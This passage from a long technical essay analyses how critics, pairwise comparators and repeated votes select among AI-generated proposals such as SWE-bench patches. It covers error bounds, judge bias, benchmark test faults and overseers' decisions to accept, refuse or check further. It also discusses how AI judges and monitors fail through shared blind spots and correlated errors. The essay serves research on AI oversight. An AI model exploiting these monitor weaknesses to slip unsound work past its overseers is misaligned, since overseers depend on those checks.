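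In this table, the critic lowers the bound more than the comparator does, with fewer calls. One round of critic calls takes k calls, here eight, and multiplies the bound by 0.7. One round of comparator votes takes k(k − 1)/2 calls, here 28, and with σ at 0.1 multiplies the bound by only 0.98. The critic does better because a single rejection shows that a patch is unsound, while a single comparator vote only shifts the odds a little. Even a critic that caught fewer than 1% of unsound patches per call would lower the bound as much per call as the comparator. All of this depends on the critic never rejecting a sound patch.

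### When the critic rejects good work

Suppose the critic wrongly rejects a sound patch with probability γ on each call. Over m calls, the chance that it rejects a particular sound patch at least once is at most mγ, and Sunkaraneni and colleagues add this term to the error bound. With γ at 0.01 and ten calls, the extra term is 0.10, ten times the error we were willing to accept. This is close to the true figure for independent calls, which is 9.6%. If the pool contains several sound patches, one of them may still survive, but we can't assume that when stating the guarantee.

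More critic calls make this problem worse as long as one rejection is enough to remove a patch. The remedy is to count rejections and set a threshold. For example, we can keep a patch if the share of calls that reject it is below the midpoint between γ and β. To cause a mistake in either direction, that share must then stray from its expected value by at least (β − γ)/2. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of this to e^(−m(β − γ)²/2) for each patch. To keep the total error below δ across k patches, it is enough to use

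m ≥ 2 ln(k/δ)/(β − γ)²

calls per patch. With β at 0.3 and γ at 0.01, this comes to 159 calls per patch, or 1,272 in all, compared with 200 for the perfect-mannered critic in the table. Exact binomial probabilities give a better figure. If we make 34 calls per patch and discard any patch with three or more rejections, the error is already below 0.01, at a cost of 272 calls. Either way, the critic's price now depends on the square of its edge, as the comparator's does. A critic with β equal to γ is useless at any price, and the critic from the earlier SWE-bench measurements, with a β of 0.04 and a γ of 0.06, is no better than that.

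Sunkaraneni and colleagues tried different thresholds on the eight patches that GPT-5.4 nano wrote for each SWE-bench task. Each patch went through five critic calls, and five comparator votes then decided between each pair of patches that remained.

| Approvals needed out of five | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 0 (no critic) | 75.8% |
| 1 | 76.4% |
| 2 | 76.4% |
| 3 | 76.2% |
| 4 | 76.2% |
| 5 (one rejection removes a patch) | 76.0% |

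As the theory predicts, a lenient threshold removes some bad patches, and stricter ones start to remove good patches as well. But the best and worst results differ by only three tasks out of 500, so the table is better evidence that the critic did little harm than that any particular threshold is right.

### Many steps in a row

The guarantee so far covers a single choice. If a task takes at most L steps and the chance of an error at each step is at most ε, the chance of any error in the whole task is at most Lε. This holds even if the steps aren't independent. For example, a poor choice of wording at step 3 may make step 4 harder, as long as the chance of an error at step 4 is still at most ε in whatever state the work has reached.

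To keep the total selection error of a 20-step task to 0.01, each step can have an error of at most 0.0005. The votes needed per pair at σ = 0.1 rise only from 439 to 589, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, L. The total number of votes grows slightly faster than L, to about 330,000. The proposer must also become more reliable. If each proposal is sound half the time, all eight proposals fail in one step out of 256, so the chance of this happening at least once in 20 steps could be nearly 8%.

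*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed that repeated voting can keep a model accurate through a very long task. The researchers used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, they repeatedly called GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, until one answer led every other by three votes. Each call started fresh and included only the current position, the previous move and a strategy for solving the puzzle.

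If a single answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers agree (the worst case), the chance that a wrong answer gets a three-vote lead first is 1/(1 + (p/(1 − p))³). The model's error rate was roughly one in a thousand, so this chance is about one in a billion per move, or one in a thousand for the whole puzzle. The system completed every move correctly. As in the committee's case, the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the total number of votes grows as s ln s.

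Three votes were enough for a million steps because the signal was very strong. Each move had exactly one correct answer, and the model almost always gave it. The errors also seem to have been nearly independent. In two separate runs over 10,000 sampled moves, the model made no mistake on the same move twice. To make errors more independent, Meyerson and colleagues discarded answers that were unusually long or badly formatted, which they had found to be signs of correlated errors. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting. Software repair has none of these advantages. The agent isn't given a correct strategy already divided into steps, and the comparators are far less accurate.

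### Cheaper ways to hold the vote

Comparing all 28 pairs is more than the guarantee needs. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, analyse a knockout tournament in which proposals meet in random pairs and only the winners go on. With N proposals and K votes per match, the selection error is at most

⌈log₂ N⌉ e^(−2Kσ²).

The logarithm appears because we only have to follow one sound proposal through the rounds. It has to beat any unsound proposal it meets, but if it meets another sound one, either can advance. Eight proposals take three rounds, so at σ = 0.1 the tournament needs 286 votes per match for an error of 0.01. Its seven matches take 2,002 votes in total, instead of 12,292.

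A stopping rule like the one for the Towers of Hanoi would also save votes. At σ = 0.1, voting until one patch leads by 22 votes takes about 110 votes on average and makes each comparison as reliable as 439 fixed votes are guaranteed to make it. Comparing two equally good patches would take longer because the votes would split evenly, but the committee can stop early since it doesn't matter which one wins.

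The knockout also shows why a few votes can be worthwhile even though the guarantee requires hundreds. Suppose each proposal is sound with probability p, and a single vote decides each match. The winner is sound if both proposals are sound, which happens with probability p², or if exactly one is sound and the comparator picks it, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p)(1/2 + σ). The total probability is p + 2σp(1 − p). If p starts at 0.5 and σ = 0.1, the three rounds raise the chance that the winner is sound to 55%, then 60%, then 65%, a gain of 15 percentage points from seven votes. The last few points before 99% require many more votes.

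One weakness of the knockout is that a single loss eliminates a proposal for good. Both the knockout and the committee also assume that the comparator has a positive edge on every pair of a sound and an unsound proposal, which Chen and colleagues call somewhat restrictive. Their alternative is a league, which ranks each proposal by its average win rate against random opponents. The league can still work when the comparator reliably gets certain pairs wrong, as long as some sound proposals have a higher average than every unsound one. Its guarantee is only useful for large pools. With eight proposals, the formula's upper limit on the probability of error is above 6 even under the best possible conditions, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

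On GPT-5.4 nano's patches, with five votes per match, the knockout solved 74.6% of the SWE-bench tasks and the all-pairs method solved 75.8%, a difference of six tasks. The all-pairs method is probably worth the extra votes here, because comparing patches takes little compute relative to writing eight of them.

### What the committee achieved on SWE-bench

In the main experiment, the committee solved 76.4% of tasks, against 67.0% for a single run of GPT-5.4 nano and 79.0% for a perfect selector. Its oracle-gap recovery was therefore

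(76.4 − 67.0)/(79.0 − 67.0) = 78%.

This figure depends somewhat on the starting point. The 67.0% comes from a separate run, while choosing at random among the eight patches would have solved 68.4%. Measured from 68.4%, the committee recovered 75%.

The committee needed far fewer than the 439 votes that the bound gives for an edge of 0.1. The next table shows how the result changed with the number of comparator votes without a critic. The costs are the researchers' estimates and include writing the patches.

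| Votes per pair | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random patch) | 68.40% | $0.90 |
| 1 | 75.48% | $0.97 |
| 3 | 76.16% | $1.10 |
| 5 | 76.19% | $1.24 |
| 15 | 75.89% | $1.85 |

The first vote added seven percentage points for seven cents. The next two added less than one point for 13 cents, and the twelve after that added nothing. With three votes per pair and no critic, the theoretical bound is at least 14 even for a comparator that is always right, so it is uninformative about results like these.

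So few votes were enough for two likely reasons. First, a guarantee has to cover the hardest pool that fits the assumptions, such as one sound patch among seven unsound ones, whereas many SWE-bench tasks had mostly sound patches, so even a poor selector would do well on them. Second, the total is an average over tasks. If a comparator strongly favors the right patch on most tasks and the wrong patch on a few, it will reach its final score almost at once, and more votes will only reinforce its choices in both groups.

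Generating the proposals accounted for most of the cost. In a version with five critic calls and three comparator votes, judging accounted for only 2.8% of the text that the models processed, because a coding agent reads many files before it writes a patch. On mathematics problems, where solutions are short, judging accounted for 98%. Extra votes add relatively little to the cost only when proposals are expensive. The money could also be spent on a stronger proposer. Sunkaraneni and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger model from Anthropic, had a reported score of 76.4% at $1.05 per task, although the conditions differed too much for a fair comparison.

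The gain from selection varied widely between the four models that proposed patches, even though the selection rule was the same for each, with three comparator votes and no critic.

| Proposer | Random patch | Selected patch | Perfect selector | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.4% | 75.7% | 79.0% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.4% | 72.3% | 79.2% | 46% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 53.8% | 67.1% | 76.6% | 58% |
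| Gemma-4-31B | 56.0% | 61.0% | 74.8% | 27% |

The score for GPT-5.4 nano is half a point lower here than in the cost analysis, which used the same patches and the same number of votes, so small differences between selectors don't mean much. For Gemma, choosing the shortest patch would have solved 62.8% of tasks, more than the comparator did. The same rule solved only 29.4% on the Qwen3.6-35B-A3B patches, far below a random choice, so it isn't safe in general.

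*SWE-World* (2026) also compares selectors on the same benchmark. Its coding agent solved 55.0% of tasks in one attempt. When a verifier trained to predict test results chose among eight attempts, the agent solved 68.2%. Two older verifiers reached only about 59.5%, one levelling off at around five attempts and the other fluctuating after three. All three chose among attempts by the same agent, so the difference of almost nine points came from the selector.

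### Why scores run out and comparisons do not

A larger pool of proposals offers more potential gain but gives a critic more chances to be fooled. Sunkaraneni and colleagues measured this on GSM-Plus by taking subsets of two, four and eight answers from one fixed pool. Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote the answers, and Qwen3-1.7B judged them.

| Answers in pool | Perfect selector | Comparator | Critic | Majority vote | Tied for critic's top score |
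|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.1% | 49.1% | – | 49.1% | – |
| 2 | 63.6% | 60.2% | 57.0% | 49.6% | 56% |
| 4 | 75.0% | 69.7% | 61.2% | 59.7% | 80% |
| 8 | 83.6% | 75.5% | 62.8% | 66.9% | 93% |

The comparator recovered between 77% and 80% of the available gain at every pool size. The critic's share fell from 54% with two answers to 40% with eight, and by then a simple majority vote did better. The critic's score is the number of times it approved an answer, so it has only a few possible values. As the pool grows, several answers are more likely to share the highest score, and the procedure then chooses among them by their position in the list. This does no harm when all the tied answers are correct, but the loss in accuracy shows that many ties included wrong answers.

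This suggests using a critic to discard clearly bad proposals, which it does score differently from the rest, and a comparator to choose among those that remain. It also explains why adding a critic improved the SWE-bench result only slightly. The comparator could usually reject a bad patch without help.

### When no sound proposal appears

A selector can only choose from the proposals it is given. On SWE-bench, the committee failed on 118 tasks. In 105 of them, none of the eight patches passed the hidden tests, and in the other 13 the committee overlooked a passing patch. Even a perfect selector would therefore have prevented only about a ninth of the failures.

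More proposals help less than the average success rate suggests, because tasks differ greatly in difficulty. If GPT-5.4 nano had the same 68.4% chance of success on every task, eight independent attempts would all fail on only one task in 10,000. In fact, all eight failed on 21% of tasks. The average combines bugs that the model nearly always fixes with bugs that it almost never fixes.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues describe this by letting the chance of a sound proposal, q, vary from case to case. The probability that k proposals all miss is the average of (1 − q)^k over the cases, and it splits into two parts:

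chance of a miss = B + R(k).

B is the share of cases in which q is exactly zero, which they call *blind spots*. In these cases, no number of further proposals from the same source will help. R(k) comes from the cases where q is above zero but the proposer has been unlucky so far. It shrinks towards zero as k grows, though sometimes slowly. If a model fixes a bug once in a hundred attempts, the chance of at least one fix in eight attempts is only 8%, and reaching 95% takes 299 attempts.

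Over a task of L steps, the full limit on the error is then

L × [B + R(k) + k²(1 − β)^m e^(−2rσ²)].

More proposals reduce R(k), and more judging reduces the last term, but neither changes B. To reduce B, an overseer needs a different source of proposals, such as another model, better tools or a hint from a person. A second model helps with blind spots only if it can solve some cases that the first can't.

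An experiment can't measure B directly, because a model that fails eight times on a bug may still have a small chance of fixing it. Doubling the pool from eight patches to sixteen raised the perfect selector's score only from 79.0% to 79.2%, a gain of one task. This suggests the model has very little chance of fixing most of the remaining bugs, at least as the hidden tests judge them.

### Faulty tests in the benchmark

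Some of those apparent blind spots may be faults in the tests. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one test imports a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a patch that fixes the bug but gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

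OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model often failed, so the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark is lower. But 82 faulty tasks is a large number compared with the 105 tasks on which all eight of GPT-5.4 nano's patches failed. The audit doesn't show how much the two groups overlap. If they overlap heavily, faulty tasks, rather than the proposer's limits, account for much of the 79% ceiling.

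The tests also accept faulty patches. *SWE-ABS* rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, and the rank of every one of the top 30 repair systems changed. But stricter tests can reject acceptable patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that SWE-ABS found its new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks were tied to the developers' particular fix, and had to revise or remove them before the main evaluation. *SWE-Proof* (2026) reports that for 26.8% of passing patches, an automated auditor could find a test that separated the patch from the developers' fix, although a patch can behave differently from that fix and still be acceptable. The software's maintainers apply a different standard, as the title of METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) indicates. Its reviewers were four active maintainers of three of the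 benchmark's twelve projects.

Models may also have memorized the answers. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the developers' fix or specific wording from the task description for at least some tasks. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which once estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%, now labels it "Flawed". SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement OpenAI recommended, also has faulty tasks. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* describes a project that collected 119 tasks reported as faulty, out of the benchmark's 731, and revised 102 of them, mostly because their tests were too narrow.

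These faults affect the committee's results unevenly. All the selectors chose from the same patches and faced the same tests, so the committee's eight-point gain over a random choice is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain. Wrong labels would tend to understate a comparator's advantage, since it gets no credit for preferring a sound patch that the tests reject. Memory could overstate it, because a comparator that recognises the developers' fix doesn't need to work out whether it is correct. The critic thresholds differ by only one to three tasks, far fewer than the number of faulty tasks, so these differences don't give an overseer a good reason to choose one threshold over another.

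## Why does asking again sometimes not help?

Repeated votes make a comparator reliable only if it is more likely to be right than wrong on every pair it sees. Measured accuracy is usually an average over many pairs, so it can be high even if the comparator is usually wrong on some of them. On those pairs, extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

Suppose comparator A is right 70% of the time on 80% of pairs and 30% of the time on the other 20%. Comparator B is right 90% of the time on 45% of pairs and 40% of the time on the other 55%. With a single vote, A is right on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of pairs and B on 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4 = 62.5%. The table shows how their accuracy changes when we take the majority of several independent votes.

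| Votes per pair | Comparator A | Comparator B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 67.0% | 63.1% |
| 5 | 70.2% | 62.1% |
| 15 | 77.0% | 56.7% |
| 101 | 80.0% | 46.2% |
| Limit | 80% | 45% |

With enough votes, the majority answer for a pair will be whichever one the comparator gives more often. Accuracy therefore approaches the share of pairs on which the comparator is right more than half the time. For A this share is 80%, and more votes will not raise it. With a single vote B is slightly more accurate than A, but with many votes its accuracy falls below 50%.

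A small trial of B could be misleading, because three votes do slightly better overall than one. Voting quickly removes B's occasional lapses on the easy pairs, raising its accuracy there from 90% to 97% with three votes. Its accuracy on the hard pairs falls more slowly, from 40% to 35%.

The σ in the committee's guarantee is the smallest edge on any pair of a sound and an unsound proposal. That edge is −0.20 for A and −0.10 for B, so the guarantee applies to neither, even though their average edges are 0.12 and 0.125. The comparator edges that Sunkaraneni and colleagues measured are also averages, so vote counts calculated from an edge of 0.04 or 0.09 are enough only if the comparator's edge is at least that large on every pair. To check this, a reviewer would have to collect many votes on each pair in a labelled sample and examine each pair's results separately.

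### Random error and bias

An error is *random* if it varies from one call to the next, for example because a language model samples its words and sometimes follows a poor line of reasoning. *Bias* is the part of the error that stays the same however often we repeat the call. Repeating the call averages out random error but does not reduce bias.

Bias can also come from the judge's input. In the SWE-bench experiments, Sunkaraneni and colleagues cut each bug description to 2,000 characters and each patch to 8,000 before showing them to the judge. If the faulty line of a long patch comes after the cut, the judge will miss it on every vote.

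The order in which a comparator sees two patches can also bias its choice. If it tends to prefer the first patch, asking again in the same order won't remove that preference. Sunkaraneni and colleagues therefore asked about each pair in both orders and counted a win only if the same patch won both times. A comparator that chooses by position then produces a tie. Swapping the order helps because it changes the feature that caused the error. Qwen3.6-27B gave consistent answers in the two orders on only 74% of the SWE-bench pairs, and Qwen3-1.7B did so on 85% of the GSM-Plus pairs.

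### When the bias is larger than the difference

Bias does the most harm when two actions are close in quality. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) worked out how close they must be for this to be a problem. They train agents on long tasks, such as finding and buying a product on a simulated shopping site, where the only feedback may be whether the agent succeeded. Their method, SCALE, uses a critic that predicts the probability of eventual success from the work so far. An action earns credit if it raises this prediction.

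Suppose the critic's average score for an action can differ from the true chance of success by at most d. The average scores are then guaranteed to rank two actions correctly only if their true chances of success differ by more than 2d. For example, if two actions lead to success 62% and 55% of the time and d is five percentage points, the critic might score the better action at 57% on average and the worse one at 60%. Running more *rollouts*, which means letting the agent play out each action more times, only gives a more precise estimate of those two wrong averages.

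This is a worst case. If the critic overrates both actions by the same amount, their order doesn't change. But even when the true difference is too large for bias to reverse the order, bias increases the number of trials needed to detect it. In Liu and colleagues' analysis, the number of trials needed to rule out a worse action grows roughly as 1/g², where g is the true difference minus twice the bias. For two actions 20 points apart, raising the bias from 5 points to 8 reduces g from 10 to 4, so the number of trials rises about sixfold.

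The analysis also suggests a way to exchange bias for random error. SCALE's score for an action is a weighted mix of the critic's later predictions and the actual outcome of the task. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets the weights. If each prediction is off by at most ε and the task lasts H steps from the action onwards, the bias of the score is at most

(1 − λ^(H−1)) ε.

When λ is 1, the score depends only on the outcome, not the predictions, so it has no bias. But each run yields a single success or failure, which makes the score very noisy. It would take about 400 runs of each action before the gap between 62% and 55% was twice its standard error. That is a lot of runs, but enough of them will eventually give the right order, which is not guaranteed with a biased critic.

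Liu and colleagues also tested critics trained in the ordinary way, to predict future reward. They stopped an agent partway through a task, sampled several possible next actions, completed the task several times from each one, and compared the average results with the critic's ranking. The critic ranked pairs of actions less accurately the further they were from the end of the task, and far from the end it did little better than chance. Part of this decline may come from the test itself, because early actions often make less difference to the outcome and a few runs can't reliably rank actions that are nearly equal. Adding the success prediction raised the agents' success rates by up to 4.1 percentage points over the other training methods tested.

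### Different models, same mistakes

If one model has a blind spot, the obvious remedy is to ask another model. This works only if the other model is right where the first is wrong. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, give a standard formula for the effect of shared errors. If K judges each err with probability ε, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, the variance of their average error is

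ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ]/K.

Averaging the scores of K judges reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent judges would, where ρ is the correlation between any two judges' errors. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance shrinks as 1/K. If ρ is 0.5, three judges reduce the variance only as much as 1.5 independent judges would, and any number of judges reduces it less than two independent judges would.

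SLMJury tests how well 16 small open models, none with more than 14 billion parameters, judge whether another model's answer is correct. Each judge receives the question, the answer and a reference solution. Each setting covers 64,824 judgements on mathematics, science and general reasoning. The best single judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. Laddha and colleagues then formed all ten possible juries of three from the five best judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, a gain of about 39 judgements, which is within the margin of error.

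The top three judges also tended to accept, and between 60% and 65% of their errors were acceptances of wrong answers. If most of the answers were right, this tendency is stronger than it seems, because the judges had fewer chances to accept a wrong one. For example, if four fifths of the answers were right, a judge with Phi-4's accuracy would accept about a third of the wrong answers and reject only about 5% of the right ones. A majority vote among judges with this tendency would mostly preserve it.

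Some of these shared errors may be errors in the labels. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, all five of the best judges scored between 79.4% and 79.7%. Laddha and colleagues attribute the low scores to the common sense that the task requires, but the judges had the reference answer and mainly had to check whether two choices matched. The labels came from a program that extracted the final answer from each response and counted the response as wrong if it could not find one. If such a response was in fact correct, every good judge would accept it and be marked wrong. This could explain both why the best judges all stopped near the same score and why they seemed inclined to accept answers. Voting still did not help on this test, but the result is weaker evidence of how often the judges were mistaken together.

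*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) measured shared errors more directly. It compared two kinds of judge. Three of the judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, are ordinary language models that reason before answering. The other two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, are "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. All five scored the same material against the same written criteria, such as the grammar of an essay on a five-point scale, and the paper compared their scores with human ratings.

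The sample was Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of seven datasets, 84 in all. The three language models each judged all 84, and 242 of their 252 verdicts (96.0%) gave the same wrong answer as Jev. If the errors had been independent, the expected share would have been 50.3%. That baseline is high because it already allows for habits the judges share, such as marking everything too low. The language models repeated 86.5% of the Decider's most confident errors, against an expected 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors, and the original three models repeated 97.2% when told to reason harder.

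In this study, judges shared errors most often when Jev was most confident, so an overseer can't assume that several confident judges are right because they agree. Juries that took the median verdict never did significantly better than the most accurate single judge. Referring a decision model's low-confidence cases to a language model gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the confidence cut-off with hindsight.

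Here too, the human labels may be the explanation. On the datasets with several human raters, the raters disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors, so the models may have given the same defensible answer that happened to be outvoted. The models may also share training data. The Decider's developers labeled some of its training data with a model from the same family as GPT-5.6 Luna. Another possibility is that the models lack scoring conventions that the raters knew. Rao and Callison-Burch could not separate these causes. Whatever the cause, extra judges of this kind add very little for an overseer who wants to predict the human ratings.

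Earlier work suggests that the problem will get worse as models improve. Rao and Callison-Burch cite Kim and colleagues' 2025 comparison of more than 350 models, in which larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. They also cite *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025), which found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

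A critic's similarity to the proposer is the similarity that matters most. A coding agent that misses urlize()'s dependence on escape() will write patches like Trae's, and a critic that misses it too will approve them. The critic may still look excellent on bugs written by people, because those bugs come from different blind spots. A useful test would measure the critic on mistakes made by the proposer it has to check.

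### When a simple rule does as well or better

On Blocksworld, a simple plan checker did as well as the committee. Sunkaraneni and colleagues also report several other cases in which their learned selector didn't improve results or made them worse. The table compares the selector with taking a single proposal and with a rule that takes less compute. For the programming contests, the single-proposal figure is an average over proposals, and elsewhere it is the first proposal's success rate.

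| Task | Single proposal | Learned selector | Cheaper rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Gemma's patches | 61.8% | 61.0% | 62.6% (most similar to the others) |
| CommonGen | 80.5% | 73.0% | 80.5% (most common answer) |
| AlphaNLI | 86.2% | 86.3% | 87.0% (most common answer) |
| Programming contests | 70.2% | 75.2% | 75.2% (public tests) |

The comparator's verdicts may have contributed nothing to the Gemma result, even though the comparator seemed to beat a random choice by five points. Gemma's first patch passed on 61.8% of tasks, and the selection procedure breaks ties in favour of the patch that comes first in the list. A comparator that declared every pair a tie would therefore also have scored 61.8%.

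The similarity rule was the only free rule that beat a random choice for all four proposers, but the comparator beat it by 4.9 to 9.7 points for every proposer except Gemma. An overseer could not have known in advance that Gemma would be the exception without testing both methods on a sample of tasks with known answers.

The comparator had a harmful bias on CommonGen, where success means writing a sentence that includes every concept in a given set. Comparators alone reduced the success rate to 72.7%, while critics alone left it almost unchanged at 80.7%. Sunkaraneni and colleagues explain that the comparator's preferences did not match the exact requirement. It may have chosen sentences that read more naturally over clumsier ones that used every concept. If so, more votes would have made it choose the wrong sentence more consistently. The full committee processed 28 times as much text as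 a single attempt to get this worse result.

On AlphaNLI, a test of choosing the more plausible explanation for a pair of events, the committee used 11 times as much text for a gain of 0.1 points. On the programming contests, it did no better than running the public tests that came with each problem. Learned selection clearly helped on mathematics and on most of the SWE-bench pools, but these two results suggest comparing it with the available rule that needs the least computation before adding more votes.

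### Combining critics that fail differently

A second judge can help less when both judges are often wrong on the same cases. Suppose two judges are each right on 90% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 1%, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would be right on 99%. If one repeats 80% of the other's errors, both are wrong on 8%, and even a perfect rule would be right on only 92%.

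Judges who make different errors can correct each other only if one of them is right. ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by language learners, was the exception to the pattern in Rao and Callison-Burch's data. The three language models repeated the Decider's confident errors there no more often than chance would predict. But all 36 of their verdicts on those essays were still wrong, so a second opinion from any of them would not have corrected any of the Decider's errors. In 20 of the 36, the model was further from the human rating than the Decider was.

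Giving a judge new evidence is a more direct way to change its errors. Repository access, for example, roughly doubled the same comparator's average edge on SWE-bench. A mechanical check can also catch mistakes that language models tend to share. For CommonGen, a short program could check for the required words while a model judged whether the sentence made sense. The program would accept an absurd sentence that contained those words, and the model might overlook a missing word, but a sentence would have to pass both checks to be accepted.

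When several verifiers are available, giving them equal votes can be less accurate than using the best one alone. If their errors are independent, each is equally accurate on sound and unsound proposals, and the two kinds are equally common, the best weight for a verifier with accuracy p is ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose one verifier is 90% accurate and four others are 70% accurate. An equal vote among the five is right 89.0% of the time. The formula gives the strong verifier a weight of 2.20 and the others 0.85 each, so the others outvote it only when all four disagree with it. The weighted vote is right 91.7% of the time.

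These weights require us to know each verifier's accuracy, which normally means collecting labelled examples. Sunkaraneni and colleagues cite FUSE, a 2026 method for combining verifiers with no labelled data. The general idea of learning accuracy without labels is easiest to see with three verifiers. Let a be a verifier's accuracy rescaled to 2p − 1, so that it is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. Under the same assumptions, the rate at which verifiers 1 and 2 agree, rescaled in the same way, is c₁₂ = a₁a₂. Similar equations hold for the other two pairs, and together they give

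a₁² = c₁₂c₁₃/c₂₃.

For verifiers with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70%, the strong one agrees with each of the others 66% of the time, and the two weak ones agree with each other 58% of the time. Rescaled, these rates are 0.32, 0.32 and 0.16. The formula gives a₁² = 0.64, so a₁ is 0.8, which corresponds to the strong verifier's actual accuracy of 90%.

Now suppose the two weak verifiers are copies of one model and always agree. Their rescaled agreement is 1 instead of 0.16, so the same formula gives an estimated accuracy of 66% for the strong verifier and 100% for the copies. The weighted vote would then follow the copies every time and be right in 70% of cases, even though a 90% accurate verifier was available. Without labels, this method can't distinguish verifiers that agree because they are right from verifiers that agree because they share a mistake. More elaborate methods try to model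 the correlations, but they still need an assumption about which agreement to trust.

Liu and colleagues' SCALE uses outcomes instead of agreement to decide how much weight to give its success critic. The weight is the product of two scores. The first is the fraction by which the critic reduces squared prediction error compared with always guessing the average success rate. The second is the share of the variation in outcomes that the critic explains. If half the tasks succeed, always guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 0.25. A critic with an error of 0.20 and no overall tendency to guess high or low would score 0.2 on both measures and receive a weight of 0.04. A critic that does no better than the constant guess gets zero weight, so it does no harm.

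But this weight also depends on the critic's average performance. A critic can predict success well across thousands of situations and still rank two particular actions in the wrong order, and a high weight would then give that mistake more influence. Disagreement among critics signals a possible mistake, but an error they all share produces no disagreement. An overseer who can label only a few cases should therefore include some on which all the critics agree.

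## When should an overseer accept, refuse or ask for more checking?

A critic's approval makes it more likely that a proposal is sound, but the overseer also has to consider what happens if the approval is wrong. Let p be the probability that the proposal is sound, given everything the overseer has seen. Let B be the benefit of a sound action and L the loss from an unsound one, both compared with refusing. Accepting is worth pB − (1 − p)L on average, and refusing is worth zero, so the overseer should accept when

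p > L/(L + B).

If accepting a bad patch does as much harm as accepting a good one does good, an overseer should accept a patch only when it is at least 50% likely to be good. That threshold rises to 99% if the harm is 99 times as large as the benefit.

The probability p that an approved proposal is sound depends on the share of all proposals that are sound, as well as on the critic's error rates. Suppose a critic accepts 95% of sound proposals and 5% of unsound ones. If half of 10,000 proposals are sound, it accepts 4,750 sound and 250 unsound ones, so p is 95%. If 1% are sound, it accepts 95 sound and 495 unsound ones, so p is about 16%.

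Further approvals are easier to follow in odds. Each independent approval from this critic multiplies the odds of soundness by 95/5, or 19.

| Approvals | Half of proposals sound | 1% of proposals sound |
|---|---|---|
| One | 95% | 16% |
| Two, independent errors | 99.7% | 78% |
| Three, independent errors | 99.99% | 98.6% |
| Two, fully shared errors | 95% | 16% |

If the overseer accepts a proposal only when it is at least 99% likely to be sound, one approval isn't enough, even when half of all proposals are sound. A second approval is enough if the critics' errors are independent, but it adds nothing if the critics always make the same mistakes. When 1% of proposals are sound, the overseer needs four independent approvals. The overseer also has to keep its estimate of the share of sound proposals up to date, since training the proposer can change that share.

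Real critics can be much less informative. In Shen and colleagues' Django experiment, the reviewer accepted 94% of the sound patches and 47% of the unsound ones, so its approval only doubled the odds that a patch was sound. Its rejections were stronger evidence, because each divided those odds by about nine.

### When another check is worth its price

Before deciding, the overseer can ask for a better check, such as a new test, a stronger model or an hour of a person's time. Suppose the check is always right and uses resources worth c. The overseer then gets the benefit B if the proposal is sound, avoids the loss L if it is unsound, and uses up c either way, so checking is worth pB − c on average. Checking is better than refusing if p is above c/B, and better than accepting if p is below 1 − c/L.

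For example, suppose a good patch is worth $100, a bad one costs $9,900 and the check costs $50. The check is worth buying when p, the chance that the patch is sound, is between 50% and 99.5%. At 16%, the patch isn't worth checking, so the overseer should refuse it. At 95%, accepting without the check would lose $400 on average, while checking would gain $45. At 99.7%, the overseer should accept without the check. If the check cost more than $99, it would never be worth buying.

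A check is less useful if it makes mistakes, and useless if the overseer would do the same thing whatever the result. Factories also have to choose between accepting, refusing and checking further. Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing*, describe a critic for adjustments to machines that cut titanium rotor blades. It checks whether each recommendation is physically plausible and within safety limits, then passes it on for human approval, sends it back for revision, or escalates it to a person if the evidence is insufficient.

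### Calling a critic only for close decisions

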